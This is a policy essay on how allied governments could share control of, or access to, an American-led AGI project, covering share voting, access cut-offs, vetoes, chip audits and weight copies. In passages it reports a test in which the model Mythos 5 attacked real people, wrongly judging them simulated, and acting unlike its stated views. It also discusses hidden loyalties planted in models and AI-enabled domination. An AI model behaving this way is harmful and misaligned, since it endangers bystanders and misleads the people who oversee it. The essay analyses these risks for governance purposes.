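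The shares could have different voting rights. Bostrom imagines class A shares with one vote each, class B shares with 10 and class C shares with 1,000. Anyone could buy class A shares. Citizens of countries that had agreed to rules for responsible AI could also buy the other classes, though the company might reserve class C for founders and other key parties. These numbers are only illustrations, but under a scheme like this, a large investor might have little influence over decisions.

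Suppose the company has 900 million class A shares, 90 million class B and 10 million class C, all with the same claim on profits. Together, the shares carry 11.8 billion votes. An ally that buys 100 million class A shares gets 10 percent of the profits but 0.8 percent of the votes. The owners of the class C shares get 1 percent of the profits and almost 85 percent of the votes.

Bostrom suggests that a single foreign country might own up to 20 percent of the company. An ally that bought that much class A stock would have only 1.7 percent of the votes. One class C share has as many votes as 1,000 class A shares, so the class an ally can buy matters more than the limit on its holding. In the August 2025 revision, Bostrom also mentions a "golden share", which can give its holder a veto over specified decisions, but he does not propose giving one to an ally.

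The company would remain under American law even if allies held a large block of votes. The US government could forbid a product, halt the development of more advanced models or vet the staff. It already reviews foreign investments for security risks, and can limit foreign owners' votes and access to information. In replies to readers of the revised version, Bostrom describes a "dual veto" in which the company can decline to build a dangerous system and the host government can forbid it. Allies hold neither veto unless they have enough shares to control the company.

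They also have no guaranteed use of the AI. Bostrom acknowledges that the United States might restrict sales of the most capable systems abroad. An ally could then receive dividends from a system that its hospitals and armed forces were not allowed to use. The United States, where the company would be based, would also collect much of the tax revenue.

Bostrom mainly argues that property rights may protect foreigners better than treaties do. Congress can override a treaty in American law by passing a later statute. But the Constitution's Fifth Amendment requires the government to follow due process and pay fair compensation when it takes property, and foreign shareholders can sue under it. Bostrom contrasts this with the Quebec Agreement, which did not stop Congress from ending nuclear cooperation with Britain in 1946.

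This protects an investor's money better than its influence. Bostrom gives the example of the Black Hills of South Dakota, which the United States promised to the Sioux Nation in an 1868 treaty and then seized after gold was discovered there. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled the seizure illegal and awarded compensation, but the Sioux have refused the money because they want the land back. If the United States nationalised an AI company, a court might similarly compensate an ally for its shares without restoring its votes. Bostrom also notes that emergency laws let the government freeze foreign assets.

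He therefore suggests further protections. The company could keep some data centres and weights abroad, and foreign governments could hold the shutdown keys described above. American politicians could promise not to nationalise the company or impose punitive taxes on it. Influential Americans who owned shares would have their own reasons to oppose a seizure.

One reader objected that the model would legitimize a huge windfall for founders and early investors who had made the world less safe. Bostrom replied that governments could tax the largest gains more heavily, as long as the taxes did not amount to confiscation. He also compared the model with a project run by the US government alone, which would exclude the 95.8 percent of people who live outside the US. His model would at least let many of them buy a stake, though the poor could buy very little.

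### Deadlock, leaks and American refusal

All three writers worry that shared control would be slow. Belfield leaves the decisions to the United States, and Bostrom leaves them to company managers and regulators, because he thinks new rules would take too long in a fast-moving crisis. MacAskill accepts some risk of deadlock, but only on major decisions. The core idea, according to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), is that allies can secure most of the benefits of an international project with influence over relatively few decisions.

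This answer works well for budgets and contracts, which the American majority decides, but less well for deployment. Four founders could keep a dangerous model from the public, but they could also delay one that the project urgently needed to defend against a rival's cyberattacks. How much a delay matters depends on the size of the project's lead, which is one reason MacAskill wants such large training runs.

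Shared projects may also leak. Belfield cites the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs, who had British citizenship, though he notes that several Americans spied for the Soviet Union too. He would put the computing clusters in the United States and let its security agencies protect them; allies already accept strict rules for shared intelligence. The security measures would place a considerable burden on staff, who might have to accept intrusive vetting, work in windowless rooms and leave their phones outside.

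Forethought's replies include limiting membership, requiring strong security from every contractor, and giving the founders only encrypted pieces of the weights. In discussing its Intelsat report, Forethought adds that countries inside the project would have less reason to develop their own frontier AI, which they might publish.

Protecting the project from spies can conflict with protecting it from seizure by the United States. The American sites in Belfield's design would be easier to guard, but also easier for the United States to seize. MacAskill and Bostrom propose foreign data centres, which would make a seizure harder but give spies more places to attack.

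The largest obstacle is that the United States may not want partners. Belfield himself rates an allied project as less feasible than a private or purely American one, though he ranks it first on legitimacy, safety and several other criteria. His argument about costs also becomes weaker if private investors keep paying for American AI.

MacAskill replies that allies could offer researchers and a secure supply of chips as well as money. If that failed, they could threaten to withhold chipmaking machines, close their markets to American AI or build their own system. He admits that many of these threats look unlikely today, but thinks governments would behave differently if they believed AGI was close. He also asks relatively little of the United States, so the threats might not need to be very credible.

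The shutdown switches would require more of the United States, and MacAskill concedes in a footnote that it might not accept them. His alternative is for each founder to own some of the project's chips and be able to destroy them if others break the agreement. If ownership were proportional to equity, an average ally could destroy less than 2 percent of the chips. That would register a protest and do some damage, but it would not stop the project.

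Belfield thinks allies could gain leverage by preparing a joint project without the United States, but he calls this very much a second-best option. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on American protection against China, so Washington could pressure them to stay out.

MacAskill has also become less sure that governments should build AGI together at all. In another footnote, he says he now thinks it more likely that companies will solve AI safety for commercial reasons, and that AI improving its own software will lead to less dramatic progress than he once feared.

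### Proposals for a project without the United States

Other recent writers assume that the United States will refuse to give allies a vote. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) argues that mid-sized economies could pool their computing capacity and train competitive frontier models within a few years. Members would not need to bargain with Washington for a vote, but they would have to divide control among themselves.

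In *The Moonshot*, Leicht sketches a project by a group of liberal democracies. He thinks governments would have to pay for it because private capital markets in these countries are too small, and no single government could afford it. He also expects the United States to respond with pressure on trade and military cooperation, which only a committed group could resist.

European countries have taken a much smaller step. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that they have agreed to set up the European Future AI Lab, a public-private venture to work on frontier models. The lab should open in the second quarter of 2027 with just over €1 billion in initial funding. That might pay for useful research, but it is less than 1 percent of the hundreds of billions that Belfield expected a leading computing cluster to cost by 2030.

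In another essay, "Alliance Engine", Leicht argues that Europe has the industrial data and expertise to make AI useful in factories but lacks frontier models. The economist Cristina Caffarra (2026), in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*, calls his idea of combining these strengths with American models "a recipe for further capture". Her objection also applies to Belfield's partnership, in which allies might contribute things of lasting value in return for access that the United States could withdraw.

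Unlike these projects, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, to stop the development of superintelligence. Only those two countries would sit on its executive council at first. Other states could join later if they had significant power or specific leverage over AI development, so a country such as the Netherlands might earn a seat by controlling chipmaking machines instead of by paying for a share.

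## Which right allies would need, and for what

An ally's choice between a share of use and a part in decisions should depend on what it fears. If it fears being left poorer than the lead state, a share of use can be enough, provided the ally can count on receiving it. If it fears a catastrophe that would reach every country, a share of use will not protect it, and it needs a say in training and deployment. If it fears domination by the lead state, it needs limits on how that state uses AGI, a way to verify that the state keeps to them, and assurance that the model the ally receives does not secretly serve someone else.

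### Being left poorer

If an ally mainly worries that its companies and hospitals will lack tools that their American counterparts have, it needs enough computing time on a good enough model and has little reason to care who chairs the board. But it does need a guarantee that it will still have that time next year. In 2026 allied governments learned how uncertain access can be without one.

That April, the American company Anthropic gave selected organisations a preview of Mythos, an AI model that had found thousands of software vulnerabilities. Anthropic wanted to add about 70 companies, but the White House objected, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Newsquawk's *Anthropic looks to give more companies and organizations access*, which summarises a Nikkei report, adds that the plan included Japan. American officials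 reportedly worried about security and feared that more users would leave the US government with too little computing power.

In early June Anthropic offered the EU access after weeks of negotiation, but the EU lost it within days, as Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of the same model with stronger safeguards that was on general sale. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company could not quickly sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

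Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. British hospitals, financial firms and government researchers lost a tool they had built into their work, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. The article also cites a Telegraph report that Britain had asked for an exemption and that a source close to President Trump saw "zero chance" of one.

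On 26 June the United States let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of trusted companies and agencies, all of them American. It lifted the restrictions four days later. Access was interrupted for less than three weeks, which probably did little lasting economic damage. But the Commerce Department can withdraw access again, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). Joining Pax Silica, the American supply-chain initiative, gave the EU and several European governments no claim on the strongest models. Axios points out that they joined while Washington was restricting their access to those models.

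These governments had no treaty that promised them a share. A treaty would have strengthened their position, though Turkey's removal from the F-35 programme suggests that a signed agreement may not be enough. An ally would also want the treaty to promise it each new model on the same day as American users get it.

The ally would also want a rule for shortages. Suppose a centre normally provides 100 hours, with 75 for the lead state, 5 for the ally and 20 for other partners, but loses 20 hours to a power failure. If everyone's hours fall by the same proportion, the ally gets 4. If the lead state takes its full 75 first, the ally and the other partners divide the remaining 5 in proportion to their normal shares, and the ally gets 1.

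An ally could also ask for several months' notice of any cut-off, so that its hospitals can switch to another system in time. These promises would be more credible if the lead state also had something to lose, such as access to the chipmaking machines that some allies control. The ally would need only one narrow decision right, a veto over changes to the formula for its share. Japan has this protection on the space station, where the board cannot vote to reduce Japan's percentage.

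### A catastrophe that would reach every country

Partners can disagree about whether to deploy a dangerous model even when they believe the same test results. In an invented example, deploying a model early would yield gains of 100, which the partners divide by share. It would also carry a 2 percent chance of a disaster in which each country would lose 500, so each country's expected loss is 10. The lead state gets 75 percent of the gains, so it expects 75 − 10 = 65 and goes ahead. An ally with 5 percent expects 5 − 10 = −5 and would rather wait.

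The lead state would accept any chance of disaster below 15 percent (75 ÷ 500), while the ally would accept only a chance below 1 percent. They would disagree about every model whose risk fell between those figures. This result assumes that both countries would lose the same amount in a disaster. If the lead state would lose 15 times as much as the ally, just as it gains 15 times as much, the two would always agree.

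If the ally doubles its share to 10 percent, it expects to gain 10 and lose 10, so it is indifferent. But the larger share gives it no power over the decision, and the chance of disaster is still 2 percent. If the disaster happens, the extra 5 will cover little of the 500 loss, and the lead state may be unable to compensate anyone.

Compensating allies for accepting the risk can be reasonable if only a few countries face it. With one lead state and five allies that hold 5 percent each, the expected loss is 10 per country, or 60 in total, which is less than the gain of 100. The lead state could raise every ally's share to 10 percent and still have a net expected gain of 40. If more than ten countries face the same loss, the expected losses exceed the gains, and no division of the gains could compensate everyone. A catastrophe from AGI would presumably affect far more than ten countries, most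 of them outside the project. An ally's veto could protect those countries too, but only when using it also served the ally's own interests.

Partners rarely have to choose between deploying a model now and never deploying it. Suppose six more months of tests would reduce the gains to 80 and the chance of disaster to 0.5 percent:

| Choice | Lead state (75% of gains) | Ally (5% of gains) |
|---|---|---|
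| Deploy now | 75 − 10 = 65 | 5 − 10 = −5 |
| Test for six months, then deploy | 60 − 2.5 = 57.5 | 4 − 2.5 = 1.5 |
| Never deploy | 0 | 0 |

The lead state still prefers to deploy now, because it would lose 7.5 by waiting. The ally would gain 6.5 if the project waited. In this case, the ally needs only a right to delay deployment, which is a much smaller concession than a right to forbid it.

### What allied testers can find out, and what they can block

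An ally that wants to delay a dangerous model first has to find out that it is dangerous. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests leading companies' models for such dangers. In April 2026 it reported that the Mythos preview was the first model to complete its simulated 32-step attack on a computer network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute also helped look for ways around Fable 5's safeguards before that model went on sale.

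Testers can learn things that a customer would probably miss. In July, during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often concluded, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of a simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly.

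But the institute can test only the models that companies choose to give it. On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute first, although comparable American organisations had received it, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The company gave no public reason. The institute had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so this might have been an exception. But on 25 September Kelly (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that, according to reports, the institute would not get new models from either company.

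Even with full access, the institute could not stop a release. On the scale of decision rights, it has information and perhaps consultation, and it can lose both. The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex wrote that an institute "has no teeth" if it depends on volunteers.

The US government has much more power over these companies. An executive order of 2 June asked them to voluntarily submit models for 30 days of safety testing before release. But ten days later, the Commerce Department took two Anthropic models off the market with a letter. Anthropic complied, although export experts told Reuters that the legal basis was shaky because foreigners use these models remotely and nobody ships them abroad.

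An allied government can restrict a model on its own territory but cannot stop Americans from using it. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair process set out in law. A treaty could give allies a part in such a process.

Power over public release might come too late. Chatham House notes that restricting models just before release does not slow the development of more capable ones. The July incident also showed that a model can threaten outsiders while testers are still studying it. An ally would therefore want a say before the project starts its largest training runs and before its staff start using a new model internally. Belfield suggests that before a large run, developers might have to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe. In a joint project, allied experts could review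 it.

### Domination by the lead state

Even an ally that trusts a model to do what the project wants might fear the project's future aims. MacAskill and rosehadshar (2026) explain in *Thoughts on AGI and world government* how the first AGI project could become a de facto world government. By default, the project's governing board would have the final say over how the AI behaves. If AI then improved fast enough, it might soon be able to run almost the entire economy, disarm other countries and prevent anyone from building a competing system. They call this speculative but think it is too plausible to ignore.

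They illustrate the benefit of shared control with a very simple model. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the leader of a democratic country has authoritarian impulses. If one leader controls the project, the chance of an attempt at autocracy is 20 percent. If four leaders would all have to take part, it falls to 0.2<sup>4</sup>, or 0.16 percent.

The calculation treats the leaders' intentions as independent, but a war or an economic collapse could push several governments in the same direction at once. The number of leaders a would-be autocrat needs also matters. If the United States could seize the data centres and run the model by itself, only the US leader would be needed, however many allies sat on the board.

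An ally that fears domination would therefore want limits on use that the lead state cannot remove alone. The most basic limit would be a promise not to use AGI against partners, like the one Roosevelt and Churchill made about the atomic bomb. Allies might also want a say over other military uses. A recent dispute between the US government and Anthropic suggests that Washington would strongly resist this.

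### The dispute over Anthropic's limits on military use

The dispute began when the Pentagon demanded to use Anthropic's model Claude for all lawful purposes, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug*. Anthropic refused to permit fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass domestic surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then labelled the company a "supply chain risk", a designation normally applied to foreign adversaries.

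Other parts of the government still wanted Anthropic's models. The National Security Agency had access to Mythos, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* (2026). But on 5 June 2026 a national security directive required agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology.

Anthropic challenged the Pentagon in court, and in August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic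 asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

American negotiators could use the same argument against allies. A foreign government that holds part of the key to a model, or can block its use in a war, also has influence over that model.

An allied government differs from a company in ways that mostly help the ally. The Pentagon can replace Anthropic with a competitor, but it could not so easily replace a country that hosts the project's data centres or makes essential equipment. Anthropic's limits on the use of its models were terms of sale, which bind only a customer that accepts them. A treaty's limits would bind the United States until it withdrew or broke them, and either would damage the alliance. The company's one advantage is that it can sue the US government under the Constitution, whereas an ally would have to rely mostly on diplomacy.

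The appeals court ruled only on one company's designation and did not address what limits the United States may accept in a treaty. Allies could use the court's reasoning to argue that if a supplier's influence over a model can threaten American security, American influence over the models in an ally's hospitals and armed forces can threaten that ally's security.

### Checking the limits and the model

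A promise to limit the use of AGI is worth more if allies can check it. Belfield describes one method, in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to random chips in a data centre. If a chip doesn't respond in time, it may be in use for an undeclared training run. If 1 percent of a very large centre's chips are secretly in use, an auditor who challenges 300 at random has about a 95 percent chance of reaching at least one of them (1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>).

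This method works only on chips the auditor knows about, and it doesn't reveal what a chip is computing. Allies could use it to detect a secret training run, but not to tell whether an approved model is drafting a trade report or planning a cyberattack. For that, their own staff would have to examine records of how people use the model, which American intelligence agencies would be very reluctant to allow. Allies can therefore verify limits on training more easily than limits on military use.

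The lead state could also gain control through the model itself, by training it to serve American interests in ways that an ally would not notice. For example, the model could check an ally's software and report every vulnerability except the few that American intelligence agencies want to exploit. A reader of MacAskill and rosehadshar's essay raised a similar problem with openly released models, which could contain a backdoor that serves the organisation that made them.

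Ordinary tests might miss a hidden loyalty, because the model could behave well in every situation the testers thought to try. Asking the model would not be conclusive either. Järviniemi and colleagues found, in a study that was not about hidden loyalties, that a model's answers about an attack could be a poor guide to whether it would attack.

Allies would have a better chance of finding a hidden loyalty if their own engineers worked on the training team. They would also want records of the training data, and the weights so that they could examine the model directly. The United States would have to share much more than it did on the F-35, where no partner received the source code needed to modify its aircraft's software. Even then, allies could probably make a hidden loyalty harder to plant but could not prove that none existed.

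### Deadlock, races and expertise

There is a serious case against giving allies any veto. Forethought's note on an Intelsat-style project warns that an international project would be more bureaucratic than an American one. The bureaucracy could make it fall behind competitors, or lead it to make incompetent decisions that end in the catastrophe the allies fear. An ally could also use its veto to extract unrelated concessions, for example by blocking a safe model until it received a better trade deal.

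Delay can even hurt the ally that asks for it. In the earlier example, suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a rival deploys a poorly tested model during the six months of extra tests, and that this model has a 5 percent chance of causing the same disaster. That risk adds 7.5 to each country's expected loss. If deploying now would have stopped the rival, the ally's expected payoff is −6 if the project waits and −5 if it deploys, so the ally should let it go ahead.

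An ally that believed these numbers would not use its veto. The danger is that an ally might misjudge the race or use the veto to bargain over something else. The lead state could also exaggerate a rival's progress to avoid a delay, so allies would need their own information about the race.

A time limit would reduce the damage from a misused veto. For example, one ally could delay a model for 30 days, matching the voluntary testing period in the executive order of June 2026, and several allies together could extend the delay. If the project were six months ahead, a single 30-day delay would use up about a sixth of its lead. Nine partners delaying the same model in turn would use up the whole lead, so the treaty should allow only one delay by a single ally per model. It could also permit limited emergency use of the model during a delay, for instance to defend against a cyberattack.

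Another objection is that most allies lack the expertise to use a veto well. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* attributes the EU's early lack of access to Mythos partly to the absence of a European body that could deal with Anthropic on the same technical level. An ally that doesn't understand the test results will either approve whatever the lead state proposes or object at random.

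Britain's experience suggests that a mid-sized country can acquire the expertise. It set up its institute in 2023. With £100 million of public funding, the institute soon gained access to leading companies' models by running safety tests. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, says the British institute has more overall capacity than its American counterpart. Smaller allies could pay for a joint institute, which would cost little compared with a share in an AGI project.

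But expertise did not guarantee that the British institute would receive Mythos 5.1. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) reported that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, started testing Mythos 5 in September. By then Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1. An ally therefore needs a right to receive each model in time to test it, as well as people who can test it.

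### A copy of the weights instead of a vote

An ally might do better to give up its vote in exchange for a copy of the model weights on its own computers. A vote helps only if the lead state respects the result. Britain held a veto over the atomic bomb but had no physical control over it, and the veto lasted less than five years. An ally with a working copy of the model doesn't need anyone's permission to use it, so its hospitals could keep running the model if another letter like the one of 12 June arrived.

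The ally could also adapt the model to its own language and laws, search its own networks for weaknesses and use the model in ways Washington disliked. If the ally expected to lose most board votes, this independence could be worth far more than its seat.

However, a copy of a model becomes outdated. Britain's AI Security Institute tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. On cybersecurity tasks, they performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. If the gap stays this small, then after about half a year an ally with a copy of the best American model could be no better off, at least in cybersecurity, than a country that downloaded a free model.

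A copy would make the ally independent only until it wanted an update, which the lead state could refuse. A treaty could require the project to deliver every new version on the day of its release, but the ally would again be relying on a promise.

An ally with a copy also needs enough computers to run it and people to watch for misuse. Anthropic expects someone to eventually find a way around any model's safeguards, and it relies partly on monitoring to catch attacks. Each copy is also another target for thieves. If nine countries each had a 1 percent chance of losing their copy in a given year, there would be an almost 9 percent chance of at least one loss that year.

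A copy of the model can replace a vote if an ally mainly fears losing access. It does not stop the lead state from deploying a dangerous successor, so the ally in the numerical example would still face its 2 percent chance of disaster. It also offers little protection against domination if the lead state has a newer model and far more computers, or if the copy has a hidden loyalty.

### Where a narrow veto would be worth most

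An ally that wants a veto will have to choose carefully what to ask for, because the United States is unlikely to grant many. A veto is worth most over a decision that could do permanent harm, that the ally cannot protect itself against in another way, and that can wait a few weeks without much cost. By these standards, the ranking might be:

| Rank | Decision | What the ally fears | Form of veto |
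|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Setting or changing the model's goals, especially whose instructions it follows | Domination | Several allies must agree |
| 2 | First use of a more capable model, including inside the project | Catastrophe | One ally can delay it briefly, and several can extend the delay |
| 3 | Starting a training run above an agreed size | Catastrophe | Allied experts must review the safety case first |
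| 4 | Releasing the weights | Catastrophe | Several allies must agree |
| 5 | Military use | Domination | A ban on use against partners, and allied consent for a short list of other uses |

Allies most need a veto over the model's goals, because those goals could determine who holds power afterwards and because one model may help to train the next. The project can also settle the goals months in advance, so a dispute over them need not delay anything urgent. The veto should cover the original text, later changes to it, and rulings on unclear rules. Allies should agree on the first version before they pay, while the lead state still needs their money.

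A say over the first use of a new model ranks above a say over the start of training because the partners will have test results before first use. As Belfield notes, developers often learn what a system can do only after training or even deploying it, so an ally that had to decide before training would mostly be guessing. But a large training run is easier to detect than misuse of the finished model, so a review before training would still be useful.

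Releasing the weights is irreversible, but the lead state will rarely want to give away its best model, so allies would seldom need a veto over release. A veto over military use ranks last, even though military use may be what allies fear most. The United States would resist such a veto, and it would be worth little because allies would struggle to check whether the United States was complying.

Allies should have the power to pause the project, perhaps when any three of them agree, and a fixed-term veto over resuming work. They should not have a veto over the pause itself, because any one partner could then keep a dangerous project running. For safety tests, an ally would probably gain more from its own laboratory and guaranteed early access to each model than from a vote on someone else's results.
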